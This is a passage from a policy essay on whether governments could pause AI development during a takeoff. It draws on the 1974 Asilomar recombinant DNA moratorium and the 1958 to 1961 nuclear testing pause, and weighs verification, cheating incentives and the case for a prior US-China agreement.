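Scientists have paused a fast-moving technology before. In July 1974, less than a year after biologists published a practical way to copy spliced DNA in bacteria, Paul Berg and ten colleagues wrote to the journal *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

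The case resembles AI in its speed and in how few laboratories could do the work. It's also close to what Amodei means by pacing, since the biologists used the time to agree on precautions and then carried on. But they gave up only a few months of experiments. They had no enormous debts to pay, and little reason to fear that a rival who ignored the letter would gain a permanent lead.

The rivalries over nuclear testing were more like those over AI. In August 1958 the United States offered to suspend its tests, and by early November the Americans, British and Soviets had all stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years without any agreed inspections. Then the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, set off a bomb within days and tested the largest one in history two months later. In 1963 the three countries banned all tests except underground ones,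 for which they had failed to agree on inspections.

So a few hostile powers can stop quickly without trusting one another, but one of them may use the pause to prepare. An AI halt would be harder to keep. Countries could detect most nuclear tests from far away, but they can't see from outside what a data centre's chips are doing. A government would also have more to gain by cheating, because a secret nuclear test does little to speed up the next one, while secret months of recursive self-improvement could produce a lead that the other side never closes.

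### Takeoff speed and prior agreement

People would act too late if a takeoff lasted only months and governments had agreed on nothing beforehand. The US government might stop American companies within days, as it did with Fable, but Chinese companies could continue. The nuclear test-ban treaty took almost five years to negotiate. Even an informal pause, like the one in nuclear testing in 1958, would take weeks to arrange and might collapse if one side suspected the other of cheating.

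If the takeoff lasts two or three years, the objection that there is too little time is much weaker, but people would have to start early. An American pause of 6 to 12 months could give negotiators time to arrange an informal halt with China, and then a formal one with inspections. If people spent the first two years arguing about whether the takeoff was real, they would be little better off than in a fast takeoff. If the takeoff lasted several decades, lack of time would no longer be a good reason to expect failure. If one arrangement failed, governments could try another, though they might still decide that the benefits of AI were worth the risk.

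Prior agreement matters most when the takeoff is fast. If inspectors already knew where the large clusters were, and the United States and China had agreed which findings would trigger a halt, the two governments could stop large training runs in days. The objection would then fail for a takeoff that needed such runs, even one lasting only months. It could still hold for a takeoff that relied on better software and a few hidden chips, or if one government refused to halt when the agreement required it. As of December 2026, the two countries have no such agreement and have only taken steps towards a hotline.
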